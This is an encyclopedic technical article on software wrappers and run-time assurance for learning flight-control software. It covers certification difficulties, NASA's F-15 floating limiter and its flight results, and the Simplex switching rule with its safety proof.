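# Software wrappers as a runtime safety layer around learning software in aircraft

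## Learning software in aircraft and the idea of a wrapper

In aviation, a software wrapper is a set of trusted functions around a component that engineers do not fully trust. The wrapper monitors that component in flight and limits, corrects or replaces its commands before they endanger the aircraft. This practice, usually called run-time assurance in the engineering literature, predates the current interest in machine learning. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), a set of NASA recommendations written mainly for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lists several examples already in service. One is a system on military aircraft that warns the pilot of an imminent collision with the ground and takes control if the pilot does not respond.

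Machine learning increases the need for a wrapper, because a component that learns its behaviour in training or in flight is hard to check with the methods aviation authorities have relied on for decades.

### Fixed, learned and learning controllers

A flight control system turns pilot or autopilot inputs into movements of the elevators, ailerons, rudder and other control surfaces. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues divide this job between two loops in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*. The outer loop, or executive program, handles navigation and guidance, tracks the health of the aircraft, warns the pilot if the flaps are in the wrong position for the speed, and decides which inner loops run. Its logic consists of true-or-false conditions. The inner loop works quickly to hold the aircraft in the desired state. It compares that state (a pitch angle of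 three degrees, say) with the measured one and computes a command from the difference.

The most common inner-loop controller is the proportional-integral-derivative controller. If e is the error between desired and measured state, the command u is

u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·(de/dt)

The first term responds to the size of the error, the second to how long it has lasted, and the third to how fast it is changing. The constants Kp, Ki and Kd are the gains. If they are too large, the controller keeps over-correcting and the aircraft oscillates. If they are too small, the response is sluggish or even unstable. Control engineers have well-understood methods for finding safe gains from a mathematical model of the aircraft.

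One set of gains rarely suits a whole flight. An elevator has much less effect on a slow approach than at high speed, so a controller tuned for the approach would over-correct in a fast descent. The standard remedy is gain scheduling. Engineers work out a separate set of gains for each of many combinations of airspeed, altitude and aircraft configuration, store them in a table, and program the flight computer to look up the right set. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, calls this the most prevalent form of adaptive flight control in use. At any one flight condition the controller is an ordinary fixed one, so engineers can test it there in simulation and in flight. But the table takes no account of how well the aircraft is responding, so if part of the elevator has broken off, the computer looks up the same gains as before.

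Learned software gets its behaviour from training data and then does not change in flight. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), an FAA-sponsored study, gives the example of a fuel gauge. The shape of the tanks and the quirks of the sensors rule out a simple formula for converting sensor readings to fuel level, so the usual solution is a very large lookup table filled from a detailed computer model. The companies Goodrich and Barron Associates used the same kind of model to train a neural network, a mesh of weighted sums whose weights are adjusted during training until the outputs are right. They checked the network against separate data, developed a mathematical way to bound its behaviour between the test points, and fixed the weights. The network needed far less computing resource than the table. It is as static as the table in operation, but nobody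 can tell what it is meant to do by reading its weights.

Software that learns in flight keeps changing its own parameters while the aircraft is flying. NASA's modified F-15 is the plain example: according to *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, in 2006 its neural network learned in real time, altering the aircraft's handling while the flight control system injected failures on purpose. Nearly all such algorithms share one update rule:

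new parameter value = old value + K × learning error

The learning error is typically the gap between what the aircraft did and what the software's current model predicted. The learning gain K sets how big a step the software takes in response. A large K speeds up learning but tends towards instability, while a small K may make learning too slow to help the pilot of a damaged aircraft, who may need useful learning within a few seconds.

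The argument for using learning software despite these problems is that it could help control a damaged aircraft. An aircraft that has lost an aileron may still be flyable with its remaining surfaces and engines, but aircraft can lose parts in infinitely many ways, and no gain schedule can cover them all. Jacklin and his NASA colleagues advise against a learning controller where engineers can list the conditions in advance, because a gain schedule will do the job with fewer problems.

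### Why conventional assurance struggles

Civil aviation regulators approve flight software largely through DO-178, a document maintained by the industry association RTCA. Version B dates from 1992 and version C from 2011. The FAA told developers to follow DO-178B or to show compliance by some other means. Nobody had defined the other means, so, as Jacklin notes, the industry came to treat the guidance as requirements.

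DO-178 assumes that someone can specify completely, in advance, what the software should do. According to Goodloe's *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, engineers refine the requirements into a precise specification, then a design, then code, and at each step they must show how the new product traces back to the requirements and the safety analysis. The specification has the form "if condition ψ holds when the program starts, condition φ holds when it ends". Once φ is written down, testers can recognize a wrong result. They also measure how much of the code their tests have exercised. The required rigor depends on the software's design assurance level, which reflects how severe a failure would be. For the most critical software, the tests must make every decision in the code, and every condition within each decision, take each possible outcome.

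A learned component can fail this scheme at the first step. Goodloe gives the example of a program that recognises birds in photographs. Its developers may have gigabytes of examples, but it is hard to say what would count as a specification of a hummingbird. Without a specification, testers can hold back some examples and report a success rate, but this only supports a statistical argument about inputs similar to the ones they had. Measuring coverage does not help much either, because a neural network has very little branching, and a modest set of tests can activate every neuron while showing almost nothing.

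The fuel gauge avoids most of this difficulty because engineers already knew the right answer at each point from the detailed model. Goodloe makes the same point about collision avoidance, which engineers can specify because they know how to build it by conventional means. The difficulty therefore depends more on the task than on the neural network. It is greatest in perception, where engineers use machine learning precisely because they cannot write the specification.

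Software that learns in flight poses a different problem, because it changes after it has passed its tests. Its parameters are real numbers, so even a narrow permitted range allows infinitely many versions of the controller. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that testers cannot easily say what output to expect from any of them, since the correct output depends on everything the software has learned so far.

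Learning software is usually deterministic. As Jacklin and colleagues report, an adaptive program given the same inputs and starting values will do the same thing every time. But engineers struggle to prove that the learning will settle on a good answer quickly enough, and without going unstable on the way, when it may have to restart in mid-flight from whatever values it happens to have. Learning can also be harder when the controller is flying the aircraft well, because its commands hardly change while the sensors go on producing noise. The algorithm then has little to learn from except the noise, and may fit its parameters to that. Engineers can switch learning off when the error is small, or add small deliberate disturbances to the commands to keep the data informative. Both fixes work to a degree but are hard to verify.

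In 2008 Jacklin tried to locate the trouble item by item, condensing DO-178B into 25 topics and marking those that are harder to satisfy for adaptive software. There were six:

- defining the performance requirements
- defining the software requirements, including those derived from other requirements
- the verification plan
- the test cases and procedures
- the plan for the software aspects of certification
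- the life-cycle data

The last two are on the list partly because of the first four. The remaining 19, among them source code, configuration management and coding standards, are no harder than for any other flight software, although Jacklin expected the safety assessment to be more complex. The list is one engineer's judgement about a version of the standard that has since been replaced, so its value now is mostly historical. It does show that nearly all of the difficulty lay in saying what the software should do and working out how to test that.

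Some developers disputed even this, arguing that existing methods could satisfy every item in DO-178B. Jacklin replied that developers could certainly write the required documents, but that DO-178B contains no measure of whether a test plan for a learning controller is good enough. The FAA and the engineers it designates to act for it had to make that judgement, and they had no earlier approval to compare with.

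Commercial aircraft still appear to have no adaptive flight controllers. Jacklin wrote in 2008 that the FAA had certified no adaptive flight control system for use in the national airspace, apart from gain scheduling. In 2016 Wilkinson and colleagues wrote that no commercial aircraft used such controllers, though the military did, for instance in a guided bomb then in production. Work on civil approval has since concentrated on the easier case of frozen models, which do not learn in service. According to The Air Current, the first edition of the industry's new process standard for machine learning will cover only frozen models trained on labelled examples. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify even machine learning in general with confidence.

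### What a wrapper does with a command

The learning component can issue any command, good or bad, because a smaller trusted program, the wrapper, limits what reaches the aircraft. The argument for safety then depends on the wrapper, which engineers know how to specify and test. Goodloe gives the example of an autopilot built with machine learning that must keep the aircraft inside a geofence, a boundary drawn on a map. It may be impossible to specify the autopilot completely, but the boundary is easy to specify, and a computer can check the aircraft's position against it throughout the flight.

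Brat and Pai divide the wrapper into four functions: input assurance, a monitor, switching decision logic and a backup. An invented example shows how they work together. A learned autopilot is flying an unmanned aircraft down towards a survey area and must stay at least 500 feet above the ground. The aircraft is at 900 feet and sinking at 100 feet per second, and the autopilot commands it to keep descending at that rate. The backup controller can only perform a wings-level pull-up, and from this rate of descent the aircraft loses 300 feet before it levels off.

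Input assurance comes first. It must ensure that the monitor and the backup receive trustworthy data of the right kind. Here it might compare the height reading with a second sensor. It must also ensure that the monitor gets height above the ground, because even an accurate height above sea level would be useless for this purpose. The learned autopilot can receive the checked data too, but it doesn't have to.

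The monitor then checks whether the command is still acceptable. At 900 feet, a pull-up would bottom out at 600, which is above the floor, so the wrapper passes the command to the control surfaces unchanged. One second later the aircraft is at 800 feet, and a pull-up would bottom out at exactly 500. The autopilot's command has not changed, but following it any longer would mean that a pull-up would go below the floor. A real monitor would have acted a little sooner, to leave a margin for sensor error and delay.

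When the monitor signals, the decision logic disconnects the autopilot and connects the backup. In the simplest wrappers this logic is just a switch between two sources. More elaborate ones may need a protocol, for example to decide when the autopilot gets control back. The backup pulls up and levels off. It cannot carry out the survey, but Brat and Pai's scheme allows a backup to offer a reduced service as long as the service is safe.

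This monitor checked height and descent rate, but Brat and Pai also allow monitors that check the learning component's inputs, its outputs or the steps of its internal computation. In their general scheme, a monitor may receive both trusted and untrusted data, whereas under ASTM F3269, an industry standard for such architectures, it receives only trusted data. Some wrappers don't use a switch. They may clip a command that is too large or, in the case of safety filters, alter an unsafe command and leave the learning component connected.

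The wrapper must deserve more trust than the component it contains. Brat and Pai want it to be simpler than the component and as independent of it as possible, so that whatever makes the component fail does not also disable the wrapper. The wrapper's level of assurance must match the severity of the worst accident it is meant to prevent, and must never be lower than the component's. They add that using a wrapper does not remove the obligation to assure the component itself. This seems right, because if the learned autopilot needs rescuing on every flight, the aircraft depends on an emergency pull-up working every time.

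### The vocabulary

Brat and Pai observe that the literature uses run-time monitoring, run-time verification and run-time assurance interchangeably, and they try to separate them. In their usage, run-time monitoring is only the observation of a running system or its surroundings. Run-time verification is monitoring that gets its result from a verification procedure carried out while the system runs, though in practice they treat monitoring and verification as the same. Run-time assurance is monitoring plus the response it triggers, which can be a recovery manoeuvre, a switch to a backup, a shutdown or just an alarm.

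Other authors use these terms differently. Goodloe, also at NASA, uses "runtime verification" for detecting violations and responding to them, which Brat and Pai's definitions class as run-time assurance. A wrapper must be able to limit, correct or replace a command, so the term is narrower in this respect than run-time assurance, which includes monitors that only sound an alarm.

The word "wrapper" can mislead because programmers also use it for interface code that lets two pieces of software exchange data. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009), an account of the F-15 software, describes a "wrapper" of hand-written C code around the neural network controller. That code passed the aircraft's state in and the network's commands out, but had no protective function. Protection came from safety limiters that the team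 designed separately.

### The safety property

What a wrapper should guarantee can be put in one line. Let x(t) be the state of the aircraft at time t, meaning its height, speed, attitude and so on, and let A be the allowed set, the collection of all states that satisfy the stated limits. The safety property is

x(t) ∈ A for every t from the start of the flight to the end

and it should hold whatever commands the learning component issues. That last condition is what makes wrappers attractive for software that learns. If the guarantee really covers every possible command, it does not matter how the component arrived at the command or whether its parameters have changed since take-off. The guarantee still rests on the sensors, the backup and the engineers' model of how the aircraft responds.

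In the example, A contains every state with a height of at least 500 feet. An aircraft at 510 feet and sinking at 100 feet per second is inside A, but it will drop below 500 feet a moment later even if it starts to pull up, because the pull-up needs 300 feet. The monitor therefore has to work with a smaller region, the recoverable set, which contains the states from which the backup can keep the aircraft inside A from then on.

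Engineers choose the limits, and the guarantee covers only those limits. A minimum height, for example, gives no protection against another aircraft at the same height. Some dangers are also hard to express as limits. Goodloe notes that a monitor can check a geofence in flight but cannot check whether a classifier has correctly identified a bluebird. Similarly, a monitor cannot check whether a perception system has correctly judged that the strip ahead is a runway.

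The safety property also doesn't require the aircraft to do anything useful. Brat and Pai separate safety-critical run-time assurance, their subject, from the mission-critical kind, which concerns how well the system performs its job. An unmanned aircraft circling at 2,000 feet satisfies the safety property even if it never reaches its survey area. So does one whose wrapper takes control at the first sign of a descent. Engineers call it a nuisance intervention when a wrapper takes control of an aircraft that was in no danger, and the safety property does nothing to discourage this.

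## Limiting the size and speed of the learning software's commands

The simplest kind of wrapper uses no information about where the aircraft is or how it is moving. It compares the learning component's command with a fixed limit and, if the command is too large, sends the limit in its place. With u for the command and U for the largest value allowed, a clamp of this kind outputs

u_out = max(−U, min(u, U))

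A rate limit restricts how fast the output can change. If the maximum rate is R and the computer runs once every T seconds, the output can move by at most R × T at each step, however far the command has jumped. A size limit or a rate limit can each be written in a line or two of code.

Choosing U and R is harder, because software meant to save a damaged aircraft sometimes has to issue large commands. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* describes a test on NASA's modified F-15, whose stabilators, the two halves of the horizontal tail, each move as a single piece. When the test team froze the left stabilator four degrees from its normal position, the right one had to deflect another three degrees and each aileron more than five and a half, just to hold the aircraft in trim. A clamp wide enough for corrections like these will also pass a fault of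 the same size. Similarly, a rate limit low enough to make a runaway command harmless is too low for the small, quick corrections that keep an aircraft steady.

On the F-15, NASA used a limit that moves with the learning software's command. The command can change by a small amount at any speed, but by a large amount only slowly.

### The neural network's place in the F-15

The F-15 had a digital flight control system with four redundant channels and no mechanical backup. The neural network ran outside that system, on a single research processor. Larson and colleagues explain that using one processor kept the hardware and software simple but left nothing to cross-check it. The wrapper therefore had to protect against computer failures as well as bad learning. The team worried most about a hardover, a fault that drives a control surface rapidly to a large deflection and holds it there.

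The network only corrected a controller that could fly the aircraft without it. The pilot's stick movement first went into a reference model, a set of equations for how a well-behaved aircraft would respond, which produced a desired angular acceleration. A technique called dynamic inversion then ran a simplified aerodynamic model of the F-15 backwards to find the surface deflections that would give this acceleration. Since the model was imperfect, a proportional-integral-derivative controller added a correction, U_dd, and the network added another, U_ad. Leaving aside sign conventions, the demand on each axis was

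commanded acceleration = reference acceleration + U_dd + U_ad

There were separate networks for roll, pitch and yaw. Each was little more than a weighted sum of its inputs:

U_ad = W1·b1 + W2·b2 + W3·b3 + …

The pitch network had seven inputs, including the pitch error, the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) and the commands to the roll and yaw axes. The software adjusted the network's weights eighty times a second to reduce the remaining error. This let it compensate for a jammed surface without information about which surface had jammed.

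The network had two simple bounds. One capped the size of each weight, and the other was a dead zone, a band of small errors that the learning rule ignored. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes explain in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* that engineers set the dead zones at 120 percent of the errors they saw when flying moderately aggressive manoeuvres in the simulator with an undamaged aircraft. Neither bound protected against a failure of the processor itself, so NASA put the safety monitors in the redundant flight control computers.

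### A table of flight limits that tripped too late

The first monitor checked the aircraft's motion against one of two sets of limits, which the pilot selected. The limits covered angle of attack, sideslip, attitude, rotation rates, acceleration, speed, altitude and a few other quantities. In the wider set, for example, the aircraft had to stay between 15,000 and 35,000 feet, keep its angle of attack below 12 degrees, and roll no faster than 300 degrees per second. If any quantity left its range, the flight computers disconnected the network and returned to the conventional control laws, which served as the backup controller.

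The pilot had asked that no disengagement disturb the aircraft by more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways from trimmed flight (1 g is the normal pull of gravity). Larson and colleagues checked the table against this requirement in simulation by inserting a nose-up hardover. The monitor tripped at 6 g, which would match the 5 g upper limit in the wider set if the table counts from the 1 g of level flight. By then the aircraft was pitching up fast, and its momentum carried it to about 10.5 g, an overshoot of about 4.5 g, which is more than twice the disturbance the pilot would accept.

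A roll hardover went wrong differently. The engineers judged the response unacceptable, but the monitor never tripped because the sideways acceleration stayed below its limit.

Lower limits would have tripped sooner, but a monitor strict enough to catch a hardover early would also have disconnected the network during the test programme's 3 g and 4 g turns. The limits in the table could detect a bad command only after it had affected the aircraft, so the monitor had to examine the command itself to react earlier.

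### The floating limiter

The new monitor, which NASA called a floating limiter, puts a moving window around each of the network's commands. Napolitano, Perhinschi and colleagues (2004), in *Addressing Control Research Issues Leading to Piloted Simulations*, a West Virginia University study for the F-15 programme, give the formulas. Let s(n) be the command at step n, w the greatest distance allowed between the command and either edge of the window, and R the drift rate, the fastest that an edge can move outwards. The edges are then

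upper(n) = min( s(n) + w, upper(n−1) + R·T )

lower(n) = max( s(n) − w, lower(n−1) − R·T )

When the command is steady, the edges settle at a distance w on either side of it. Inside the window, the command can change at any speed, and the limiter passes it unaltered. If the command moves steadily in one direction no faster than R, the window keeps up with it, and the command can become very large over several seconds. If it moves in one direction faster than R, it reaches the edge ahead of it. The limiter then sends the value of the edge, so for the moment the output can grow only at the drift rate.

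Reaching the edge of the window starts a persistence counter and sends the network a signal to stop learning, but does not immediately disconnect it. The counter returns to zero if the command comes back inside the window. If the counter runs out first, the flight computers revert to conventional control. Napolitano and colleagues added the counter to avoid many nuisance disengagements. They also added a fixed outer limit on the command, because a command that grew slowly enough would never reach the edge of the window and could otherwise grow indefinitely.

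A single drift rate did not suit a whole test. Before a failure, the network has almost nothing to correct, so a large command is suspicious and the window should hardly move. Just after a failure, the network must make large changes quickly, and the requirements change again once the aircraft has settled. NASA therefore gave the limiter three regions (initial, transition and final), each with its own drift rate, and varied the rates by axis and by the type and size of the failure.

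The West Virginia team's first scheme was much more elaborate. It checked for nine categories of abnormal situation and calculated its bounds from running averages and standard deviations. The team considered 36 signals from the tracking errors and the networks, and in simulation none was redundant, because any of them could be the first to reveal a problem. They still cut the list to six, the three networks' outputs and the tracking errors on the three axes, to make the monitor simpler and easier to validate. They noted that more signals could shorten detection time, but so could tuning the limiter more tightly, although that would cause more false alarms.

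### A pitch hardover worked through

Larson and colleagues list the constants they tuned in the simulator. They describe the window as centred on the rate of the network's command, but the units suggest that it is centred on the command itself. The window size is in degrees per second squared, the unit of the command, and the drift rate is in degrees per second cubed, the unit of the command's rate of change. The pitch values below are for a stabilator frozen at its trim position.

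| Constant | Pitch value | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Window distance, w | 52 deg/s² | How far the command can jump from a steady value |
| Initial drift rate | 1 deg/s³ | Outward speed of the edges before a failure |
| Transition drift rate | 50 deg/s³ | The same, for 3 seconds after the failure |
| Final drift rate | 90 deg/s³ | The same, once the failure has settled |
| Persistence time | 0.10 s | Time at the edge before disengagement |
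| Range limit | 300 deg/s² | Fixed outer limit on the command |

Suppose the network is on, with no failure and a pitch command of zero. The window runs from -52 to 52. A fault then makes the command jump to 250 and stay there. The limiter sends 52 instead of 250, the counter starts and learning stops. Over the next tenth of a second, the upper edge of the window drifts to 52.1. The counter then runs out and the aircraft returns to conventional control. If the command had jumped past 300, the outer limit would have disconnected the network without waiting for the counter.

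A pitch acceleration of 52 degrees per second squared lasting a tenth of a second produces a pitch rate of at most 5.2 degrees per second. At Mach 0.75 and 20,000 feet, where most of the tests took place, sustaining that rate would add roughly 2 g to the load in level flight. That is about what the pilot had said he would tolerate, and the conventional controller can start removing the pitch rate immediately.

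After a failure the window moves much faster, which can give the network room to retrim a damaged aircraft without giving much more room to a hardover. Retrimming is a slow correction, and in the three seconds of the transition the window can move by 150 degrees per second squared, half of the full range, whereas at the initial rate it would have moved by 3. For a hardover, the edge gets only to 57 in a tenth of a second in the transition region and 61 in the final one, compared with 52.1 before the failure.

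### Results in simulation

With the floating limiter in place, the same simulated pitch hardover peaked at about 2.3 g instead of 10.5.

The team then considered the strength of the airframe and capped loads at 80 percent of the design limit load, the greatest load the structure should meet in service. They left this margin because they did not fully trust their model of the loads or the adaptive controller. A batch program ran rolls, 4 g turns and rolling reversals, inserting a hardover at a different moment in each run. These moments were half a second apart, so a 20-second manoeuvre needed 40 runs.

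In one published case, the aircraft is in level flight with a simulated fault in its canards, the small surfaces that the modified F-15 carried ahead of the wing. Without the limiter, a hardover takes the aircraft to 11 g vertically and 2.5 g sideways, and loads on the forward fuselage exceed 200 percent of the design limit. The limiter keeps the peaks to about 2.5 g vertically and less than 0.25 g sideways, and the loads stay well below 80 percent of the design limit. With a frozen stabilator, the aircraft reaches 8.5 g without the limiter and about 2.5 g with it.

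In a few runs, the limiter disconnected the network too soon, either within a few computing steps of engagement or in the middle of a manoeuvre. This usually happened because of the pitch axis and with the most severe simulated failures. Larson and colleagues responded by replacing the program's fixed stick movements with recordings of a human pilot, who could compensate for the reduced stability. This was a reasonable way to find out which conditions were fit to fly, but it did not change the limiter, so whether the limiter avoided nuisance interventions in those conditions depended on how the pilot handled the stick.

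NASA wanted a monitor that dealt with structural loads directly, and first tried to install the loads model in the flight control computers, but the model needed more memory than the computers had. The engineers later concluded that it had not been accurate enough anyway, since they had to keep adjusting its limits after flights. The limiter's constants were therefore linked to the aircraft's strength only through ground simulations, and the link held for the failures and manoeuvres those simulations covered.

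### What happened in flight

According to *Integrated Resilient Aircraft Control Project* (Bosworth, 2009), the first version of this network flew in 2006 and an improved one in 2008. The aircraft made its last flight on 30 January 2009. To imitate damage, the flight computers either froze the left stabilator or altered how the canards responded to angle of attack, which made the aircraft less stable in pitch. Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and tracked a target in a 3 g turn, with the network on and off. They rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable).

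The network did best with the canard fault. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports stability measurements at the largest fault flown with adaptation. The pitch control loop could lose about 18 percent of its gain before going unstable with the network off, and about 44 percent with it on (margins of 1.7 and 5.0 decibels). The pilots noticed less of a difference, partly because the faults were milder in flight than the simulator had predicted.

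The results with a frozen stabilator were mixed. This failure halves the effect of a pitch command and makes the aircraft roll whenever the pilot tries to pitch. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes report that without a failure, both pilots gave a rating of 2 for holding a precise position in formation.

| Left stabilator frozen at | Pilot A, network off | Pilot A, network on | Pilot B, network off | Pilot B, network on (pitch / roll) |
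|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trim position | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 / 7 |
| 2 degrees from trim | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 / 7 |
| 4 degrees from trim | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 / 4 |

Pilot A found the aircraft more responsive in the second case, and the measurements also showed an improvement, with about 30 percent less unwanted roll from a pitch input. In his two worst runs, pilot B ran into a pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft and make the motion worse. The ratings come from two pilots who were still getting used to the failure. Pilot A had also rated the first case on an earlier flight, giving it a 5, and the network was off both times.

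Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the oscillation to one weight in the pitch network. This weight fed roll commands into the pitch axis, which reduced the coupling between the two axes but distorted the roll response. A weight in the roll network could have corrected the distortion, but it never changed enough because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone even while the aircraft was oscillating. NASA had added the dead zone to prevent the network from learning too much.

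In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues found a deeper reason why the first network had needed such wide dead zones. One of its inputs was the output of the proportional-integral-derivative controller, which depends on the same error that drives the learning. This input and the error nearly always had the same sign, so the weight on the input tended to grow in one direction and raise the gain. The improved network dropped this input, had smaller dead zones and let unused weights decay. With the stabilator frozen at trim, the average rating in the formation task was 4 with no network, 5 with the first one and 3 with the improved one. In banking manoeuvres, the largest error in roll rate fell from about 14 degrees per second without a network to 7 with the improved one. In these tests, improving the learning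 software helped more than tightening its bounds, though Burken and colleagues caution that they had too few ratings to be definitive.

*Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* reports that the floating limiter caused no nuisance disengagements with normal piloting but disconnected the system in "a few instances" of aggressive flying. Bosworth, in *F-15 IFCS*, likewise attributes the only safety disengagements to very aggressive pilot inputs. This fits the design, since the pilots had to avoid pulling the stick back faster than the window could drift. Neither source gives a count or a rate per flight hour. NASA's accounts of the flights do not describe a real hardover, so the evidence that the limiter can stop one comes from simulation. The flights did establish that the limiter could run around a learning network without interfering very often.

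### The F/A-18 flights

NASA continued the work on a modified F/A-18 and finished the adaptive control flights in January 2011. *Flight Test Approach to Adaptive Control Research*, by Pavlock, Larson and Less, describes two layers of protection. The adaptive software now ran on a redundant pair of research units, with a floating limiter from the earlier work. NASA also confined the tests to speeds and altitudes at which, according to its analysis, even a full hardover could not overload the aircraft and there was enough height to recover from an unusual attitude. Software disconnected the experiment if the aircraft went outside those limits.

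The second layer is more reassuring because the structure is safe within that range even if the limiter fails. But it is hard to use outside a test programme, since an airliner has to fly at many speeds and heights and may have no room to recover at low altitude.

Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues describe three deliberately simple controllers in *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*. The most basic had in effect one adaptive parameter for pitch and one for roll. In the simulator, it coped well with the kinds of damage its parameters could represent. With other kinds of damage, or when the pilot made rapid inputs, some error always remained, and the software kept adapting until the control surfaces reached their maximum speed and the aircraft became unstable. The second version slowed the learning during violent manoeuvres and damped the growth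 of the parameters. The third added another parameter to each axis.

Five pilots evaluated the three controllers over ten research flights. Pavlock and colleagues report that all three controllers reduced tracking errors, compared with a non-adaptive controller, when NASA simulated a loss of damping in pitch or roll. The third version got the best ratings, though the aircraft still handled worse than a healthy one and was more work to fly. When the simulated failure made roll inputs disturb pitch, making the controller more complex reduced this coupling and raised the ratings to those of a healthy aircraft.

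During the flights, pilots also met unexpected "pitch bobbles" while getting into position for the tracking task. The simulator sessions had often covered only the test itself, not the manoeuvring before it. Pavlock and colleagues treat this as a warning about interactions between pilots and adaptive software that nobody had thought to test.

### Safe commands that lead to an unsafe state

Limiting the size of the learning software's commands, or how quickly they change, does not by itself guarantee the safety property, which is about the state of the aircraft.

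With the F-15's constants, a fault that made the pitch command jump from 0 to 50 degrees per second squared, instead of to 250, would fall just inside the window. The limiter would pass it, the counter would never start, and the window would settle around the new value. If nothing opposed the command, the aircraft would be pitching at 50 degrees per second after one second, about ten times the rate that the larger fault could produce before the limiter cut it off. The proportional-integral-derivative controller would treat the command as a disturbance and push back, the pilot would react, and the table of flight limits would remain as a last resort, but the limiter would contribute nothing to this protection.

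Slower hazards can also get past these limits. In the destabilised F-15 flights, Bosworth found that the weights never settled when the fault was large. After a second round of test manoeuvres, they had moved again and the gain of the control loop had risen further. He warned that continued growth could eventually make the structure vibrate. Another example is Pilot B's oscillation, which depended more on the timing of the aircraft's response than on the size of any command. A command that keeps reversing also tends to reset the persistence counter. The published accounts of those runs mention no disengagement.

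The clearest example is the learned autopilot descending towards its survey area at 100 feet per second. Its command is moderate and constant, so it would satisfy any clamp that permits a descent, and any rate limit, all the way to the ground. An output bound treats this command the same at 5,000 feet as at 700, where it is already too late to pull up above the floor. Telling the two situations apart requires a monitor that uses the recoverable set.

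## Switching to a backup controller before recovery becomes impossible

In the Simplex architecture, an untrusted controller flies the aircraft as long as a simpler, trusted controller could still recover from whatever the untrusted one does next. The design comes from industrial control. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presented it as a way to install new control software while a plant was running, and demonstrated it on equipment for making semiconductors. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) still proposes a Simplex switch as the run-time layer for vehicles that use large language and vision models.

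Lui Sha, who worked on the original design, uses sorting to explain the idea in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008). Suppose programmers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot prove that a fast one is. They can still use the fast one because it is easy to check that a list is in order. A small trusted program prevents the fast one from adding, deleting or altering items, and then checks the result. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead.

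Flight control is harder because often nobody can check whether a command was the right one. Sha instead requires only that each command leave the aircraft in a state that the simple controller can handle. The wrapper rejects any command that might take the aircraft outside those states and passes all the others, including some poor ones.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example from airline service. Its normal controller is complex software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws that had already been used on the Boeing 747 for more than 25 years. To get the benefit of both, the 777 should stay within the region where the secondary controller is stable. Neither controller learns, so the 777 is a precedent for the arrangement but not for its use with learning software.

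### The switching rule and its proof

Let φ(t; x) be the state that the aircraft reaches t seconds after the backup takes over in state x. With A as the allowed set, the recoverable set R is

R = { x : φ(t; x) ∈ A for every t ≥ 0 }

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this definition for a wrapper with a known backup. R depends on the backup as well as on the aircraft. For example, if an aircraft is too close to a cliff to climb over it but could still turn away, its state is in R if the backup can turn, but not if the backup can only pull up.

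The flight computer works in cycles. At the start of each one, the wrapper applies this rule:

- If the aircraft will stay inside A during the cycle and be in R at the end of it, pass the learning component's command.
- Otherwise, use the backup's command.

The proof that this keeps the aircraft inside A shows, cycle by cycle, that at the start of each cycle the backup could keep it there from then on, either by taking over immediately or by continuing a recovery already under way.

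The claim is true at the first cycle if the aircraft starts in R. Suppose it is true at cycle k. If the wrapper passes the learning component's command, it has checked that the aircraft will be in R at the start of cycle k+1, so the claim is true there. If the wrapper uses the backup, the aircraft moves one cycle along a path that lies entirely inside A. The rest of the path also lies inside A, so the claim is true at cycle k+1. By induction, the claim is true at every cycle. The aircraft also never leaves A between cycles, so the safety property holds.

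The argument is short because the difficult engineering is in its premises:

- The aircraft is in R when the learning component first takes control.
- The monitor measures the state correctly, or allows for the largest error its sensors can make.
- The prediction for the next cycle covers everything the learning component can make the aircraft do in that time.
- The backup flies the real aircraft at least as well as it flew the model that engineers used to work out R.
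- The check and the switch finish on time, and no fault in the learning component can corrupt or delay them.

Sha treats protection from corruption and timeliness as separate requirements, and engineers must verify both. His group proposed building the trusted controller into a programmable chip, where faults in the operating system cannot reach it. Damage to the aircraft threatens the assumption about the backup. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how the aircraft responds, and that the original Simplex design may then stop working.

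None of the premises are about how the learning component works internally, so Hobbs and colleagues conclude that engineers can change it without repeating the safety verification.

The definition of R also assumes a backup that can respect every limit at once. Some aircraft instead have a separate monitor and recovery manoeuvre for each hazard, which makes the parts easier to verify and upgrade. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, an aircraft about to hit the ground and cross a geofence might avoid the ground first, as a human pilot would, and cross the geofence while doing so. The aircraft would then break a limit even if the proof for each monitor were correct. A single integrated system can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both hazards, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

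### A worked example

Take an invented aircraft descending at 50 metres per second towards a minimum height. Its backup needs half a second to take effect, during which the descent rate stays the same. It then produces a net upward acceleration of 19.6 m/s², twice the acceleration of gravity. If v is the descent rate, τ the delay and a the upward acceleration, the recovery uses up a height of

d(v) = v·τ + v² / (2a)

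At a descent rate of 50 m/s, the aircraft loses 25 m during the delay and 2,500 / 39.2, or about 64 m, during the pull-up. The total is 89 m, so at this descent rate R contains the states at least 89 m above the floor, provided that the backup can hold level flight afterwards.

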